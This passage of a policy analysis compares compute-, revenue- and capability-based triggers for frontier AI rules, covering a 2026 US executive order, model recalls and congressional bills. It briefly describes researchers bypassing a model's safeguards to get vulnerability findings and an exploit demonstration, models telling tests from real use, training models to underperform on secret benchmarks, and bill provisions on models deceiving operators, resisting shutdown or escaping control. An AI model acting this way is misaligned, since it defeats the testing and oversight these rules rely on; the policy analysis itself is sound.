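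The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, supports controls at several stages because the risk comes from the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. Screening can stop a dangerous order even if nobody tested the model that designed it. But it does not protect a model from theft or show the government that a new model has become much better at biology, so it cannot replace testing and reporting by AI developers.

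## Measured capability as the trigger, and the US order of June 2026

Most laws on frontier AI use compute or revenue to decide which developers must test their models. A capability-based trigger would instead use test results to decide who has duties. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, takes this approach with a classified government test of models' hacking ability, although developers take part voluntarily.

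### The case for using test results

A trigger based on hacking ability would cover any model that could break into a hospital's computers without help, including the small, cheap and distilled ones that compute thresholds miss. It would leave out a much larger model that only forecasts the weather.

Maldonado points out in an essay for the Center for Data Innovation that, under a compute threshold, two developers can have different duties even if their models have identical capabilities. Maldonado calls on Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult companies and revise the definition regularly.

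Maldonado also wants the category to stay small and follow the technological frontier. That aim conflicts with a focus on danger once many developers have models with a dangerous ability. If 20 developers have models that can break into a bank, a definition based on that ability covers all 20, while one based on the frontier might cover three. Congress would have to tell CAISI which aim comes first.

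A definition must also specify how much capability is too much. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A risk threshold directly states an unacceptable level of risk, for example that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain cost by more than a certain number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to measure reliably. The paper recommends that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set a capability threshold, and base most decisions on the capability threshold.

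Suppose 500 criminal groups each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a billion-dollar cyberattack in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5%. A model that tripled each group's chance would raise the total to about 1.5%. If a government would accept an increase of at most one percentage point, it could set its capability threshold at a tripling of a typical group's chance, and testers could look for tasks that would show a model gives that much help. But nobody knows with any precision how many groups there are or what their present chances are, and a different guess would move the threshold a long way. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable.

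### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Companies' safety frameworks already use capability-based triggers. In 2026, OpenAI applied its highest trigger, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, to its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities and work out attacks on many well-defended targets with little human direction.

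OpenAI first judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level, then ran more evaluations and concluded that it did. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It released the model on September 3 with the Critical rating still in place (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), so the rating determined the conditions of release but did not prevent it.

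This sequence partly answers the complaint that capability triggers work only on finished models. A developer can test a model during training, and an early warning can lead to more tests and better security before anyone is certain that the model has crossed the threshold. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations and decided when the safeguards were good enough, while each week of delay held back its most capable product. Its decision also placed no duty on a competitor with an equally capable model.

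### What a test can show

A capability evaluation shows more reliably that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a failure may only reflect how the testers set up the task. A model's performance also depends on its settings. The most powerful version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" mode, in which it works harder and delegates parts of a task to other models, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). An evaluation without that mode could miss abilities that customers have. Users can also extend a model's abilities after release, as with the small Qwen model that Goemans and colleagues describe.

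A law based on test results would therefore have to specify the tools, time and computing budget that testers must use, and update them as users' methods improved. It would also have to specify who operates the model during the test. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a test of assisted novices could place a model below a limit that it would exceed when tested alone.

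The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models are also increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring results less trustworthy.

Lawmakers must decide whether models should be tested with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity organisations. Both would score the same with the safeguards removed, and that is the relevant score if the concern is theft of the model. With the safeguards on, Fable 5 would score much lower at hacking, which is a better guide to what an ordinary customer could do. If the trigger ignored safeguards, developers could not leave its scope by improving them, but a trigger that took them into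 account could exempt a model that becomes dangerous as soon as somebody bypasses them.

### Who tests first

If only a test result can trigger a duty to test, the duty never begins for a developer that runs no tests. The interim reporting rules in the 2023 order had this problem, because a company with fewer test results had less to report. A developer might avoid a particular evaluation on legal advice, or run a weak one and record a pass.

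Lawmakers could reverse this incentive by requiring safeguards until a developer rules out a specified danger. Anthropic chose this approach for Claude Opus 4, but as a legal rule it would also require safeguards for many harmless models. Government testing would remove the developer's control over the result, but the government would need access to the model, staff who can test it and a reason to choose that model over thousands of others.

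The usual answer is a two-stage trigger, such as Heim and Koessler's compute filter followed by tests. A filter can greatly reduce the cost of testing. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of which are dangerous, and a full evaluation costs $300,000. Testing every model would cost $300 million. A filter that selected 40 models would reduce the cost to $12 million, but if it caught only eight of the ten dangerous ones, two would go untested. Widening the filter to 100 models would raise the cost to $30 million and might catch one or both of the others.

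Besides compute, the filter could select any model distilled from one already covered, or any model that scored above a set mark on an inexpensive automated benchmark. This first stage works best when developers can predict its result and outsiders can check it. The second stage can leave more to expert judgement because it affects fewer companies. A regulator would still need a way to add a dangerous model that the filter had missed, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

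The first stage also has to trigger some security duties without proof of danger, because someone could steal a model before it can be fully evaluated.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Executive Order 14409

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it could expose vulnerabilities in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reports that concern about the model prompted the executive order. Anthropic made the model available to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The ability to find vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders, since a company can repair a flaw only after somebody finds it.

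Trump had planned to sign an order in May but postponed it, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Disagreement over how restrictive and how mandatory to make the testing programme delayed the order for weeks. The version he signed was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

In Section 1 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the administration reasons that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises "new national security considerations" that agencies need to address together. The administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", so it will work with companies to secure government and private systems and to protect American technology from theft.

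Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

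The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. The 30 days therefore count back from the first limited release, which may come well before the public release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing models.

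Unlike the 2023 order, the 2026 order has no interim compute threshold and creates no duty to report. The developer of a covered model may still decline to share the model. The 2026 order also covers a narrower range of dangers. The 2023 definition included models that could help with biological weapons or escape human control, but a model that could do either and had little hacking ability would not meet the 2026 order's test.

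The order largely avoids giving developers an incentive not to test, because government testers run the benchmarks. But it has no first stage that requires developers to come forward, so they can avoid assessment by not asking for it. It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court against the government. A developer that disagreed with the NSA's result would have no appeal under the order, while the EU's law lets a provider contest its classification.

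NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark is a firmer basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order. It could supply the agreed test that the 2023 definition lacked. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the classified benchmark does this well.

### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after the order and before the framework existed. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter telling it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both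 models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that recalling a model for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every company.

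Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the basis as a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration.

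Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back on the market. But it named the models, so other researchers with access to the report could check the result. If the tests are right, the report showed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but very little about what made the underlying model unusually dangerous. A trigger based on comparing a model with tools people already had would not have applied on this evidence alone.

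The government could reasonably have worried that one bypass would lead to others that reached more dangerous abilities. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. None of them found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. That is reassuring, but it does not prove that no such method exists, and Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find one eventually.

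Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not describe the test it had passed.

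The episode led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to start drafting a common scale for how severe such bypasses are. The proposal has four criteria: how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can obtain it. Governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. A published scale would let outsiders compare cases, though companies that sell the models would have written it.

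### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In the next case, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. An unnamed source said the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful.

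OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 but began with about 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the preview at the government's request. It released the model broadly on July 9, after what chief executive Sam Altman described as "many changes" and a "collaborative back and forth" with officials.

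Some public evidence supports the comparison with Mythos. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). A similar score on one benchmark justifies closer study, but it cannot show that two models, with their tools and safeguards, are equally dangerous. The government has not published its own results or explained which changes satisfied it.

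Astra went through the voluntary government review before its September release, in addition to OpenAI's own delay. Altman called the review a "productive process" in an interview reported in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

| Model | Who held it back | How long | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | No public release | Its ability to expose software vulnerabilities |
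| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department, after release | June 12 to July 1 | A narrow bypass, as described by Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, after a limited release | Until June 26 for some US organisations | The same report |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | June 26 to July 9 | An unnamed source's comparison with Mythos, and one benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Several weeks | OpenAI's evaluations against its Critical level |

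Capability influenced all five decisions, but only Astra's delay followed a published threshold, which OpenAI had written. The June interventions came before the order's 60-day deadline, so they provide little evidence of how well the classified benchmarks work. They show that the government was willing to act on hacking ability before it had a settled way to measure it.

### The framework finalised in August

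A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and model thresholds were classified and that the framework itself, though unclassified, would stay private. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, listed what outsiders did not know about it.

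Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at a White House meeting. By their account, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the capability or risk conditions. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit government employees' access to it and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part.

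The closed-source condition removes much of the advantage of a capability trigger, because an open-weight model could have the same hacking ability as a covered model and still fall outside the framework. The exclusion protects open-source developers from a review designed for companies that control access to their models. But a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer of an open model cannot correct a mistake afterward.

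In practice, the framework does not reach Chinese developers either. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said it was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. An unnamed source in the same article said the framework relies on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, because tests of a nearly finished model are more accurate than tests of an early version and waste less of the government's time. But when companies submit late, the government learns little about a model during training and internal use, although the order allowed developers to ask about models still under development. Thirty days may be enough for automated hacking tests, but it would be much too short for a study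 like the eight-week laboratory trial of novices in biology.

Secrecy has one clear benefit. Developers who knew the benchmark questions could train a model to do unusually badly on them, or to avoid only those tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but argues that the government should publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the NSA director's process for deciding. A developer could then judge, without seeing the test, whether to approach the government.

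Secrecy also discourages participation, because firms that the administration did not brief may not volunteer for a process they know too little about, a concern reported in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. The administration had already shown it to large companies but had largely left out open-source developers.

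### The NSA's role and the question of licensing

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a hospital group or a bank cannot tell whether it would qualify for early access.

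The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities, experience with AI and cybersecurity, and no funding from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would add time and expense. The assessors would also be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them.

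The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress in July, identified other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find a risk. The order provides no new money for the benchmarks, and the model details the government collects could attract hackers. Although the programme is voluntary, participating companies could face detailed questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

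Critics from different political camps doubt that the programme is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI began its limited preview, calls it an involuntary licensing regime and says that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do before releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

Adam Conner makes a similar argument in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. After the recall of Anthropic's models, he writes, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. He warns that a president could secretly favour one company's model over a rival's, or give one political party early access and deny it to the other. These cases are hypothetical. Conner accepts that the government may have had legitimate reasons to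 act against Mythos, but he objects that neither the public nor the courts can check whether it did.

The administration's strongest reply is section 3(c), which rules out reading the order as a licensing law. An unnamed source also told Axios that the request about GPT-5.6 was a response to the model's capability and did not reflect a generally heavier approach. But section 3(c) did not protect Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's directive stopping Fable 5 relied on separate powers. The government has not published that directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, which makes its legal basis hard to assess. "De facto licensing" fairly describes at least what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for official approval before a general release. It is less clear that developers outside the leading group face the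 same pressure, since people briefed on the framework expected it to leave many of them out.

Conner wants Congress to create a public process with clear requirements for frontier models. The president could restrict a model temporarily, but would have to disclose the decision, and courts could review it. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute makes the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

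## Bills in Congress and the White House agreement, 2025 to 2026

Congress has not passed a law creating such a power. Since 2025, its members have proposed several bills on frontier AI, with triggers that include training compute, company spending and a model's abilities. Bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Meanwhile, the White House has relied on voluntary promises from six companies.

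### Mandatory testing above a compute threshold

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its developer's revenue or spending. The developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over material such as code, weights and training data on request. It could not release the system until it had complied, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

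The government would run the programme, so a developer could not avoid a bad result by testing less. But a start-up that trained one model above the threshold would have the same duties as Google. The Energy Department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, which could take as long as passing a new law. The Senate has not passed the bill.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

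The main House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. Like the state laws, it defines frontier developers using a threshold of 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on both revenue and AI spending, which the bill adds up across affiliated companies over the preceding 36 months.

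| Tier | Size over 36 months | Duties added at this tier | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report risks from internal use, normally every three months; register with the Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for failing to register |
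| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate | $1 million per violation per day |

The penalties are much heavier than those in California's SB 53. A large developer that went 100 days without publishing a framework could owe $100 million. Fines also apply to the lowest tier, whereas SB 53's penalty section covers only large developers.

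The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. A licensed "independent verification organisation", as the bill calls it, judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations and set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements could stop companies from protecting themselves with vague promises, which SB 53 allows them to do.

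The licensed organisation judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that promised large medical advances could therefore pass with a greater risk of causing a pandemic than a less useful model could. The bill gives no method for making the comparison. The duty starts no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses an organisation with the capacity to take on a client, so a shortage of qualified assessors could delay it indefinitely.

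The FRONTIER Act would improve incident reporting more quickly. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 does so only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Poor monitoring could still delay a report, as it could under SB 53.

### Thresholds that officials can only raise

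The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. A review at least every two years would determine whether an increase was justified, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others. Raising the thresholds would work well if dozens of ordinary models passed 10^26 operations, as forecasters expect. It would not help if better training methods produced a dangerous model with 4×10^25 operations. The Under Secretary may need to lower the thresholds to cover every model that presents catastrophic risk, but the bill does not allow it. Only Congress could extend the law to a model below the current threshold.

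### From revenue towards spending

The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. The draft had the same compute threshold but measured size only by revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer and more than $500 million to count as a large frontier developer.

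A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $1 billion a year on AI would have been in the lower tier under the June draft, but the FRONTIER Act would make it a large frontier developer. A software company that earns $600 million a year, spends $100 million a year on AI and has trained one model above the threshold would have been large under the draft. The bill would put it in the lowest tier because its AI spending over three years totals $300 million.

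The heavier duties therefore fall on the companies that do the most AI development, as Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted when they proposed their $1 billion clause. However, the bill does not cover a company that trains only smaller models, no matter how much it spends.

The remaining revenue test, $50 million over three years, creates another gap. Most companies that spend $1 billion on AI would easily exceed that threshold, which averages less than $17 million a year. But a laboratory that spent $4 billion of investors' money while selling almost nothing would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. The bill would at least require it to report incidents, whereas the June draft would not have covered it at all.

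The bill measures size over 36 months and recalculates each company's status on the first day of every month, so it responds faster than California's rule, which updates status only once a year. Once the law was fully in effect, a developer whose three-year spending passed $1 billion in February would count as large on March 1 if it also met the revenue test, and its framework would be due 90 days later. But companies usually have audited accounts only once a year, so the monthly calculation would often depend on unaudited figures.

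The bill also counts more kinds of spending than Ball's draft statute. It includes all AI development, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether or not the work concerns frontier models, so a company would gain little by reclassifying frontier research as ordinary AI work. The company could still attribute the cost of shared chips to serving customers.

The definition of an affiliate appears to have a drafting error. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading could exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might not read it that way, but a company could use the wording to argue for leaving such a subsidiary's spending out of the total.

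Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the bill, defended its tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He said the bill focused only on a handful of companies. His description fits the upper tiers better than the lowest, which will grow as more developers pass 10^26 operations.

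The House referred HB9925 to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. By September 17, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Emergency orders and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power depends on how dangerous the model is, but compute also limits it, because the secretary could not act first against a model below 10^26 operations.

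The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

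An order would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the secretary decided otherwise. That would include a distilled model well below the compute threshold. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so an unrelated company that distilled the model on its own could normally continue.

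The federal government could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. The Commerce Department's June directive against Claude Fable 5 gave no details of its security concern and relied on other powers. Under the bill, the department would have to give its reasons in writing and tell Congress within three days. A future administration could still use other powers if it cited a less serious danger.

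Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the secretary acts first, and ordinary court review is available only after a final order. Anthropic's approach gives developers more protection against a mistaken or political decision, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the court considered the evidence.

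Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence either, and safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft remains a company proposal, not a bill before Congress.

### Overriding state laws

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three Democrats had helped release it.

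Safety groups also objected. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor of state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Both statements appear in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

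The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the summary makes clear that the sponsors intend it to.

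Sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The three states' definitions nearly match, so the cost of complying with all of them is probably modest now, but it would rise if the definitions diverged.

The federal bill's override of state law may cover more developers than its duties do. The override protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. If a laboratory used 10^24 operations to train a biological model that could help someone make a pathogen, the bill would not require the laboratory to report its tests and might prevent a state from doing so. The state could argue that the override does not apply to smaller models because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models. Congress could settle the question by limiting the override to developers that the federal duties cover.

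States would keep general laws that do not target AI developers, rules on how people use AI, and protections for children. California could therefore keep using its unfair competition and nuisance laws against OpenAI, but OpenAI could contest any part of the case that depended on SB 53.

The June draft also contained industry-wide whistleblower protections, which the July bill omits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that employees could use the bill's confidential channel to report an incident but would have no federal protection if their employer then fired them. SB 53's protections might survive, because whistleblowing is not one of the three subjects reserved to the federal government. Employees in states without such a law would have less protection than under the draft.

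### Reporting dangerous capabilities

On June 25, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would tie reporting duties to model capabilities. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers covered. It would have to give particular weight to whether a model could do the things that developers must report, or presented a significant risk of them.

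Developers would have seven days to report, among other things:

- attempts by a model to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or escape human control
- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt with a credible chance of success
- abilities that could materially help cyberattacks or the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- evidence that a model, without being prompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious security consequences
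- serious incidents that failed to happen only through luck or somebody else's actions

The bill would require developers to report some model abilities before anyone had used them to cause harm. It also covers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model until the model passes a threshold, however little computing power that takes. This would address the removal of safeguards from an open model, which the EU's one-third rule largely does not cover.

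The bill does not require anyone to test a model, so, like the 2023 order, it could reward developers for examining their models less carefully. Commerce would also need to learn about a small developer's model before designating it. The phrase "or other thresholds" allows Commerce to use a compute threshold as a first filter, but the bill would then have the same gap as the laws it might improve on.

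The government could use a developer's report to respond to a danger, but not as evidence against the developer or as a basis for regulating it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. This protection makes it safer for companies to be candid, but officials who wanted to penalise the conduct described in a report would have to prove it independently. Developers that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation per day.

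In PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), Moran said he wanted the government to have "the information needed to act quickly". The bill, H.R. 9477, would serve that purpose better than it would prevent dangerous releases, because it contains no power to delay one. It has no cosponsors and no recorded action since its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

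### Banning systems with "precursor" traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill's trigger is also based on capability, but it leads to a ban instead of a duty to test and report.

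The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definition covers existing systems. An overly broad definition does far more damage in this bill than in Moran's, because a developer whose harmless model was covered by mistake would have to withdraw it, whereas under Moran's bill the developer might only have to do some extra paperwork. Supporters could answer that a ban must cover precursors because waiting for superintelligence itself would be too late. That is a reason to act early, but it does not show that the listed traits separate dangerous systems from useful ones.

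The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would still have to distinguish such self-improvement from the programming help that AI developers already get from their own models.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord needs no threshold because it applies to whoever signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

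A list of names is the simplest developer-based trigger because nobody has to count computing operations or inspect company accounts, but it leaves out every company that declines to sign. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

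The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

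The duties in the White House agreement apply to the whole company, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but they are far weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act. Companies set their own standards, and the commitments remain voluntary. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date in the agreement without a completed audit.

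## Five developers compared under six scope rules

The White House agreement applies to whoever signed it. Every other rule has to sort developers by some fact about them, and the results can differ widely. Five invented developers show how:

- **A** is a US laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue. It spent $30 billion on AI over the past 36 months and trained a model with 5×10^26 operations.
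- **B** is a laboratory with no revenue. It spent $3 billion on AI last year and has a model trained with 2×10^26 operations.
- **C** is a start-up with $20 million in revenue. It took another firm's open model, trained with 2×10^25 operations, and added 10^24 more. The result is very good at hacking.
- **D** is a university with a biological sequence model trained with 5×10^23 operations.
- **E** is an overseas firm that releases the weights of a model trained with 5×10^25 operations.

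The table treats the revoked 2023 order and the unpassed FRONTIER Act as if they were in force, and assumes that A, B and E make their models available in the EU.

| | 2023 order | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | $1 billion clause | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Must report | Upper tier | Large developer | Very large developer | Covered | Depends on a hacking test; voluntary |
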